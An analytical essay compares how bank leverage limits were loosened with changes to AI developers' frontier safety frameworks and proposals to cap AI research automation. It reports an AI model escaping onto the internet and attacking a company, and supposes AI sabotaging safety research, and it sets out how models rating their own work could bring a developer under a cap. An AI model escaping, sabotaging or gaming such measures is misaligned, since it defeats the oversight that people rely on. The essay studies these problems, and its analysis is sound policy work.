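Even when a rule has a real flaw, banks can lobby over how large the correction should be. The March 2026 proposal adjusts the numbers only for recent growth, and the banks want the adjustment to go back to 2015. Barr's 2024 plan would have done so, but he paired it with higher requirements elsewhere, while the 2026 package lowers requirements overall.

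### Four tests for telling erosion from correction

Nobody can observe a regulator's motives directly, but four questions about how a limit was loosened help to separate erosion from correction.

Four questions help in judging a decision to loosen a leverage limit. The first is whether regulators measured the problem beforehand. If a limit is doing harm, someone should be able to show where and how much, using evidence that does not come only from the firms it restrains. The second is whether regulators considered less risky remedies, since a regulator who wants to fix a side effect will look for the smallest change that does it. The third is whether they set an end date or a review, either of which gives people a chance to reverse a mistake. The fourth is whether the gains went beyond the stated problem. If a rule meant to help one activity also releases capital for every other activity,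 the stated problem may not be the main reason for the rule.

| Test | 2004 SEC rule | 2020 exclusion from the SLR | 2025 eSLR rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem measured beforehand | Partly. The SEC estimated the firms' capital relief but relied on their accounts of the threat from Europe | Weakly. The Treasury market's trouble was plain, but the Board cited firms' complaints as evidence that the ratio was a cause | Largely. The agencies showed how often the ratio was binding, but did not predict how much Treasury dealing would improve |
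| Less risky remedies weighed | Yes, then dropped. The SEC gave up its limits on modelling illiquid securities and its plan for gradual introduction | Little sign of it for holding companies. The relief covered old assets as well as new ones and did not restrict dividends | Yes. The agencies tested the milder 2018 formula and rejected excluding Treasury securities |
| End date or review | No end date. Regulators tightened the rule only after the crisis | One year, and it expired on time | No end date |
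| Gains beyond the stated problem | Yes. Merrill Lynch's broker-dealer sent $2.5 billion to its parent | Yes. About half of the relief went to assets the banks already held | Small at holding companies, but insured banks can send released capital to any affiliate |

The 2004 change was the worst of the three. Models may have been a sensible way to measure hedged portfolios, but the SEC did not need to let firms model mortgage securities that nobody was trading in order to examine their parent companies. The 2020 exclusion was much larger than the evidence justified, though its end date limited the harm. The agencies made the strongest case for the 2025 cut, at least for the holding companies. They wanted the leverage ratio to serve as a backstop, and the cut did not go too far for that purpose, since the ratio still bound or nearly bound several of the main banks in early 2026. But the cut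 also freed capital for other uses, although the agencies had promoted it mainly as a way to support Treasury dealing.

These tests evaluate how regulators made a decision, and a careful process can still produce a bad rule. Regulators can also pass the first test with figures the industry chose to supply. In an emergency such as March 2020, waiting for good measurements may do more harm than acting on weak ones, so an end date matters most in emergencies.

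### End dates

When relief from a leverage limit has an end date, the limit returns unless firms persuade regulators to extend the relief. The exclusion of Treasury securities and reserves from the SLR ended on schedule in March 2021, although banks' trade groups had asked for an extension.

The community bank leverage ratio is a second case. It lets banks with less than $10 billion of assets skip the risk-based capital calculations if they hold enough capital against their total assets. In 2020 Congress ordered a temporary cut in the required ratio from 9% to 8%. The agencies then scheduled a return to 8.5% in 2021 and 9% on 1 January 2022, and kept to that schedule.

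Pressure to loosen both limits returned after the temporary relief expired. Regulators permanently lowered the eSLR in 2025, and the community bank leverage ratio is 8% again from July 2026, this time with no end date. The end dates on the earlier relief kept the stricter limits in place for about four more years and forced the agencies to make a new public case for loosening them.

### A floor set by Congress

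In 2018 Congress required the agencies to set the community bank leverage ratio between 8% and 10%. They chose 9% in 2019, expecting it to keep community banks' capital at roughly its existing level. The new rule lowers the ratio to 8%, the minimum the law allows. A bank with $1 billion of assets now needs just over $80 million of capital, down from just over $90 million.

The agencies had some evidence of a problem, since 84% of community banks qualified for the simpler scheme in mid-2025 but fewer than half of those used it. The agencies expected the lower requirement to attract more banks, partly because it would give them a larger margin above the minimum. The median bank in the scheme had a ratio of 11.9%, so few would need to change their capital. *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the change had made 348 more banks eligible, leaving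 only 60 ineligible.

About 30 people and groups commented on the proposal, and none opposed the lower ratio. One suggested limiting it to banks that used the extra capital for lending and business improvements, but the agencies adopted the proposal unchanged. With no opposition, only the legal minimum kept the ratio from going lower. The agencies also gave banks that fall short of the criteria four quarters to recover, up from two, provided they use no more than eight such quarters in five years.

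The pressure then moved to Congress. In September 2025 a House committee passed a bill that would lower the range to between 6% and 8% and open the scheme to banks with up to $15 billion of assets, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Young Kim (2025). At 6%, the $1 billion bank would need only $60 million. In July 2026 the House passed a wider bill that includes the higher size limit and a lower ratio for certain rural banks. The legislative news site Legis1 reported that 213 Republicans and 56 Democrats voted for it. The ICBA, the trade group for community banks, said the bill contained many items from its open letter to Congress.

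Setting a minimum leverage ratio in law does not end the lobbying, but it makes the minimum harder to lower. That takes votes in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, while an agency can change its own rule with a few votes and a notice in the Federal Register.

### Banks with opposed interests

A lobby is weaker when its members want different things, as in the dispute over the 2026 surcharge proposal. Part of the surcharge depends on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other financial firms and investors who may suddenly refuse to renew it. The current formula divides this funding by the bank's risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank that mostly trades and a bank that mostly lends each have $400 billion of short-term funding, but the trading bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and the lending bank has $1,600 billion. Their ratios are 0.8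 and 0.25, so the trading bank scores more than three times as high, although both could lose the same amount of funding. The Federal Reserve wants to score the amount of funding directly, which would give the two banks equal scores.

The Federal Reserve says it is correcting an error. It meant short-term funding to make up 20% of a bank's score, but dividing by risk-weighted assets pushed that share to about 30%. The change would help Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which rely more on such funding. JPMorgan estimated that each would gain an extra $1 billion to $2 billion of capital relief, while it would miss out on $13 billion and Bank of America on $9 billion. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Slams Rules That Would Spur $20 Billion Capital Hike* (2026) reported that JPMorgan had already warned in April that the proposals as a whole would force it to hold $20 billion more capital.

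The two sides have since lobbied against each other. JPMorgan and Bank of America argue that the change would favour trading over lending to small businesses, which undercuts the administration's main reason for lowering capital requirements. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley answer that it would measure risk better, and Morgan Stanley adds that it could help the Treasury market. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley executives each met Federal Reserve officials about the surcharge at least four times between March and late August 2026. Officials can learn from such disputes, because each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's figures.

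But the rivalry protects the limit less than it seems to, because all four banks support the overall cut and each wants the version that gives it the most relief. The main advocates of higher capital, Barr and groups such as Better Markets, have little to gain financially and much less money to spend than the banks. Three of the people who spoke to Reuters expected Bowman to keep the draft largely as it was because she wanted to finish by the end of the year. On 2 December 2026 the changes were still pending, and six US banks faced higher surcharges under the US rules than under the Basel formula, by the widest margin on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

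## Limits on AI research automation and how they have changed so far

Banks fight over capital rules that have the force of law, whereas AI developers wrote most of the existing limits on AI research automation themselves and can rewrite them. As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union caps how much of its research an AI company may hand over to AI, or how quickly. Instead there are company policies, some laws that require companies to publish such policies, and a 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced on 30 November as an experiment.

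### Anthropic's research threshold

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer promises to take certain precautions once its models reach specified dangerous capabilities. Anthropic adopted its framework in September 2023. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for automated research. The company crosses it if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

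Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic illustrates this with "effective scaleup", the combined gain from more computing power and more efficient algorithms. If both triple in a normal year, the scaleup is 9-fold, so a doubled pace would be 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect today without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a large part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

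After crossing the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and risk reports that outside experts review. It lists much harder recommendations for the whole industry, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

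None of these plans limits how much research Anthropic automates. A leverage limit stops a bank from growing without more capital, but a company over this threshold can automate as much research as it likes while it monitors and reports.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences, but it does not need a regulator's permission.

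### How the threshold has changed

Anthropic has changed the research threshold or its consequences six times since 2023. The reasons in the table are the company's own, from the policy's change log and introduction.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Turned an older threshold, for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own, into a prompt for further tests | AI progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate risks. The older threshold was too low to justify stricter safeguards |
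| March 2025 | Split the research threshold in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress | To make clear which safeguards each would require |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring the security standard for the lower research threshold to withstand sophisticated insiders | The main danger at that level is sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | Dropped the entry-level threshold and replaced binding safeguards with company plans and industry recommendations | One developer's restraint may not reduce total risk if others go ahead |
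| April 2026 | Specified that the pace of AI progress must double, and not the productivity of researchers | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | Ruled that a constant or slowing pace does not count, however much AI contributes | Such a trend might simply continue without accelerating |

The April change matters because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Researchers could become twice as productive long before the threshold is crossed.

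Invented numbers can illustrate the July change. Suppose AI progress peaked at 10 units a year before AI helped much. The easy gains have since run out, so human researchers alone would now manage 5, and AI brings the total back to 10. AI has doubled the pace, but progress would have to reach 20 to cross the threshold, which is twice the earlier peak and four times what people could now achieve alone.

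Anthropic's reasoning makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, since a steady total is not a runaway one. But a company in this position already depends on AI for half its progress, and its staff may understand less and less of the work. The policy covers some of that danger separately, under misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if it was far enough from the relevant thresholds or if the required safeguards were ready.

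The rewrite of 24 February 2026 replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
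| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, although it may choose to |

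The last row describes the situation where a promise to pause would have the greatest downside, and it may be the most likely one. According to Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

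Anthropic blamed a collective action problem for the end of its old promise. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the banks' argument that strict rules push business to less regulated lenders. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a competitor it expected to face.

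The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". The old policy would have required a formal case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic still published a report on sabotage risk the day of the announcement, but the rewrite removed the threshold that would have made this work compulsory.

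### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

The new version faced its first serious test within months. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

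Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In Anthropic's example, where the scaleup in a normal year is 9-fold, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a scaleup of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. The uncertainty in any such estimate is surely larger than that gap. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

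On 10 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the policy allows for expected as well as observed acceleration.

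Relying on expectations is a point in Anthropic's favour, because test scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over. The company had admitted to investors that it failed to spot an earlier acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing.

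The immediate consequences were slight. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". Its pre-2026 commitment would have required adequate safeguards before it trained or deployed such a model, whereas the current policy mostly required it to continue with its existing plans.

### OpenAI's framework and its clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers AI self-improvement and has two levels of danger, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, the promise also covers development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

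At OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, a model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. At the Critical level, a model either is an AI research scientist better than any human or speeds up development so that a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

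This is the closest thing to a stopping rule in a major developer's framework, but OpenAI had not worked out what the Critical safeguards would be, according to the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, repeated the criticism. The length of a halt would therefore depend on how soon OpenAI wrote a standard and how strict that standard was. According to the critique, outside evaluators had tested GPT-5.5 for biological, cyber and other risks, but not for self-improvement.

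OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. A group of its leaders makes recommendations, and management decides. The difficulty with this became clear in July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts questioned whether OpenAI had already passed its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its latest model, but it has made no such announcement about self-improvement.

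OpenAI's April 2025 update to its system for evaluating AI risks was the first since December 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). OpenAI renamed the "model autonomy" category "self-improvement" and stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old scores counted the effect of safeguards, while the new levels measure a model's capabilities and then require safeguards.

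The more consequential addition was that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

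These conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than Anthropic's later rewrite. OpenAI's promise holds until a rival releases something dangerous, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when rivals are far behind or careful. But OpenAI decides whether its conditions are met, and a company under commercial pressure may easily conclude that relaxing its promise adds little risk.

### Google DeepMind's framework

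Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The September version sets two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework calls for stronger protection against theft at both thresholds, with more at the second.

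The company also tightened one rule that year. It already reviewed the safety case for a dangerous model before public release, and in September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach advanced research thresholds, because a model that does AI research can cause harm before release.

Google DeepMind, though, described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Like its two rivals, it has therefore reserved some freedom to do less if a competitor does less.

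### Laws that make companies publish their frameworks

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US law to make frontier safety frameworks mandatory. Developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which includes research automation.

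SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. A developer that significantly weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law can punish a company for violating its framework, but not for replacing it with a weaker one. Fines are also small next to the sums at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

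New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also makes large developers publish safety plans and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Developers that sign the code agree to write a safety framework covering, among other dangers, the loss of human control over AI.

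The companies have responded to these laws partly by writing separate documents. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in compliance frameworks outside its main policy. OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that sorts risks into tiers, including one for loss of control, and includes a section on how the company may change the framework. Using separate documents is a reasonable way to meet several legal definitions at once, but the document with the detailed research threshold may not be the one the law enforces.

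In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data collection "are not enough", and that they had been about all that was politically possible.

### Proposals for a speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposed legislation with five elements, including limits on how fast AI may improve AI. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

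Another element would let government testers or licensed third parties block both the release and the internal training of a model. Companies would also have to admit outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees. According to Parekh, Amodei based this idea on bank supervisors. If these evaluators could also block training, they would have authority that the SEC's monitors at Bear Stearns lacked.

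Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and his own figure of 60 to 90 days to the pressure on developers to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November until at least January.

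Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop altogether, found the offer almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days, on his generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits.

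Without that assumption, the effect is much smaller, because the company can keep working with its previous model. Suppose each new model speeds up research by 20%. During a 14-day wait, the company loses only the extra speed, which equals a little over two days of work at the new pace. Over six waits, it loses about 14 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 15 days each time.

The waiting period delays research more when each new model is a bigger improvement. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set research back 7 days and a 90-day wait 45 days. The rule therefore has the least effect while progress is gradual and a larger one when progress accelerates sharply, which is when its supporters most want it to work. That is a sensible design, but 14 days is too short to slow research much even then. The main value of the shorter wait may be that it gives people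 time to test a model before it starts working on its successor.

### Pressure on public rules

The September essay won quick support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Elon Musk, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It commits the companies to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

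The accord is a voluntary programme that companies can leave, as was the SEC's supervision of investment banks. The accord is harder to enforce, since the SEC could at least have put a broker-dealer back on fixed haircuts.

AI companies and investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

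So the side that wants stricter AI rules has a wealthy corporate backer in Anthropic, while advocates of higher bank capital never had one. But Anthropic isn't disinterested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and argued against letting the industry regulate itself. A speed limit can help the leader by holding everyone in place, but it can also hurt the leader most, since a new model does more for the company that has it first. The spending figures don't show which effect is larger, and none of this money was aimed specifically at limits on research automation.

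The argument about China resembles the banks' threat to move business abroad. Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that the US lead over China is no more than six to twelve months most of the time. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers don't slow down. That is a real loss, but it leaves room for some delay. Amodei uses the argument to oppose a halt while supporting a slowdown. He also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would lengthen the lead. The size of the loss is uncertain because rivals' progress depends partly on what they learn from the leaders.

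An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for general-purpose models are separate, so the delay did not directly affect AI research automation, but it shows that lawmakers will postpone a deadline already written into law.

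Governments have sometimes restricted AI developers instead. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats this and later interventions as licensing in practice, although the administration officially denies having a licensing requirement. The episode weakens the claim that governments cannot stop a leading developer. But withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself stop the developer from using it for research, and an improvised order gives companies no fixed limit to plan around.

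### Corrections or retreats?

Defenders of the changes to the frameworks can point to real flaws in the early versions. The companies wrote them before anyone knew how dangerous capabilities would appear or how to test for them. Anthropic found that its first policy forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones, and that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid. A promise that a company would break under pressure is also worth little, and an honest statement of what it will do may be more useful to regulators.

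The 2026 rewrite also added duties for Anthropic, which must now publish a risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model over the research threshold and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now approve the reviewers and request further reviews. METR's disagreement over the factor of 1.97 became public because Anthropic had given outsiders access to its data. The SEC's auditors got that kind of access at Bear Stearns only after the firm had collapsed.

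The critics base their case on what the companies gave up. GovAI describes an earlier commitment to pause, which the current policy keeps only for particular competitive situations. The companies also revised their frameworks as their models approached the thresholds. Anthropic's July change to the research threshold took effect one week before the date by which METR thinks the company may have crossed it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies.

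The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company finds the faults in a definition when it first has to apply it. The April and July changes look mostly like such corrections, although both made the threshold harder to cross. The February change is harder to defend under the four questions applied earlier to the bank rules. Anthropic had not shown that the old promise was doing harm, and it could have taken the milder step of keeping the promise and adding an exception for when a rival actually went ahead, as OpenAI had done ten months before.

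Anthropic has since behaved better than its policy requires, delaying pretraining and adopting the 14-day wait without being obliged to do either. Its shares rose about 8% on the day it announced these measures, which suggests that investors were not alarmed by a six-week delay, though one day's price movement is thin evidence. The company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Pretraining of its next model could begin the same month.

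## How a limit on AI research automation could be worn down

No major developer has accepted a cap on the share of its research that AI may do, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a law lets AI lead at most 20% of a developer's AI research and requires any developer above that share to stop AI-led work until it is back within the cap. Anthropic would have been in breach in August 2026, according to the only published estimate of such a share.

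### What the 26% measures

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The post also covers how well staff can oversee AI agents and intervene, and how the company allocates its computing power.

Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, lists more than sixty tasks in AI development and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the task under close direction while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, "leads", AI needs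 only a high-level request, although a person still has to approve the result.

The cap would therefore depend on the line between 3 and 4, which is set by how closely someone directed the work. Epoch AI called its own ratings "quite subjective" and invited others to find better methods. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can also approve a result without understanding it, so the share is weak evidence of whether people still follow the research. They add that more than 90% of Anthropic's work had reached at least "collaborates". In most of the research that Claude did not lead, it was already doing large parts of the work.

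A limit on the share of research that AI leads also needs to specify how research is measured. Suppose a developer has 100 research tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If each AI-led task uses one unit of computing power and each of the others uses three, AI leads about 10% of the research by computing power. If the AI-led tasks use three units each and the others use one, the figure is 51%. A law that said "20% of research" without specifying a measure would let the developer choose one.

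### Meeting the cap without changing it

Suppose a rule lets AI lead at most 20% of a developer's research tasks, with every task counted equally, and AI currently leads 26 of 100. The developer can hand six of those tasks to people. If nobody is free, it can drop AI-led tasks, but it must drop eight, because each one it drops also shrinks the total (18 of 92 is 19.6%). Or it can add 30 tasks that people lead, which makes 26 of 130, or exactly 20%. All of these options are expensive, as the equivalent steps are for a bank over its leverage limit, and changing the rule would be cheaper.

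### Letting the developer's models decide

Suppose the law lets the developer's models rate the work, as Anthropic's did. If the models lower seven borderline tasks from "leads" to "collaborates", the share of tasks led by AI falls to 19% and the developer complies. This could happen without anyone cheating, because a researcher who gives an AI three intermediate instructions instead of one has directed it more closely, and a model could reasonably rate the task lower. The developer could also log 30 of the 74 other tasks as two tasks each, which again gives 26 of 130, or 20%.

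A lab could ask to have its own models measure compliance with the limit, much as the SEC let broker-dealers replace fixed haircuts with their own models in 2004. Research managers would push for this, since the limit would stop their projects. They would have a decent argument, because AI models can read the records of every task, which no team of auditors could do, and can apply the same definition to all of them.

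Surveying staff has worked badly as a substitute for tests. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR. Even if the 16 had been picked at random and all had said no, up to about 17% of the company's researchers could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its sample size, wording and framing.

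The SEC could check a broker-dealer's model against the firm's later trading results, but there is no later result against which to check a rating of "leads". The closest substitute would be for outsiders to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the AI model's answers.

### Leaving safety research out

Now suppose the law excludes safety research, which accounts for ten tasks, six of them AI-led. That leaves 20 AI-led tasks out of 90, or about 22%, which is still over the cap. If the developer's models also rate two borderline tasks as "collaborates", the count falls to 18 of 90, exactly 20%. Re-rating those two tasks alone would have lowered the share only to 24%. Both changes are modest and easy to defend, and together they bring the developer within the cap.

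An exclusion lowers the share only if AI leads a larger share of the excluded work than of the rest. Had AI led two of the ten safety tasks, leaving them out would have raised the share to nearly 27%. The developer would therefore have a reason to describe work done mostly by AI as safety research. That label is flexible because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

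The precedent for exempting safety research from the cap is the 2020 exclusion of Treasury securities and reserves from the supplementary leverage ratio. Safety researchers would ask for this exemption themselves, and they would have the best argument for any of the five routes. If the cap slows work on controlling AI as much as work on making it more powerful, part of the time it gains is lost. Anthropic accepted this reasoning when it exempted safety and security work from its 14-day wait.

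The cap has more than one purpose, which a broad exemption for safety research would overlook. The 2020 exclusion similarly ignored interest rate risk. Safety research has a harmless aim, but an AI could still sabotage it if people had stopped following the details, and developers would then trust safeguards that did not work. A narrower exemption could cover safety research only where people can show that they understand the results.

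### Raising the cap, softening it or trading it away

If regulators raise the cap to 30%, the developer complies with four tasks to spare. Anthropic's share grew by about 25 points in six months, or roughly four points a month, and at that pace the developer would reach the new cap in a month. A 50% cap would last less than six months. Each increase would make the next one easier to ask for, because the previous cap would have proved just as arbitrary.

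Every developer near the limit would want it raised. Their best arguments are that nobody can show that danger begins at 20%, and that a limit that constantly binds distorts the work done under it. The banking agencies made the second argument when they lowered the eSLR in 2025, though they could at least show how often the ratio had bound.

Lawmakers could instead keep the 20% limit but replace the duty to stop with a duty to report. A developer that breached the limit would then file a report and continue all 100 tasks, and the report would be much the same if AI led 60 of them. Investors would probably prefer this version, since they fear a halt most. A regulator might too, because a penalty too severe for anyone to impose protects nobody and gives staff a reason to hide breaches. The 2025 rule softened the penalty for insured banks in a similar way, but a breach still restricts their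 payouts, whereas a report would place almost no burden on a developer.

Finally, the government could waive the cap entirely for any developer that admits outside evaluators. Developers that already admit them would favour this, and so might an administration that has encouraged AI companies to police themselves (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

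Evaluators can learn things that can't be learned from a percentage. Chan and Huamani reported that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed its staff, and estimated how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. But this knowledge does not by itself limit what a company does. Under a similar bargain, SEC staff watched Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings grow and did not make the firm cut them.

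The table applies each change to the same developer. In every row AI still leads 26 tasks.

| Change | Share that counts | Cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 20% | Must hand six tasks to people or stop AI-led work |
| Models re-rate seven tasks | 19% | 20% | Complies |
| Ten safety tasks excluded | 22% | 20% | Must still cut back, but by less |
| Safety excluded and two more tasks re-rated | 20% | 20% | Complies |
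| Higher cap | 26% | 30% | Complies, for about a month at the recent pace |
| Report instead of stopping | 26% | 20% | Files a report and continues |
| Voluntary supervision | Any | None | Depends on the evaluators |

### How far the comparison with banks holds

Few writers have compared AI limits with financial rules in any detail, and those who have mostly looked at supervision. Amodei took bank supervisors as his model for evaluators inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues looked at US regulators' guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models, which includes documenting the models and logging and fixing problems. The 2026 revision of that guidance does not yet cover generative AI or AI agents, even those that banks use, because they are new and changing fast. Neither Amodei nor Bodkin and colleagues set out to compare a cap on research automation with a leverage limit.

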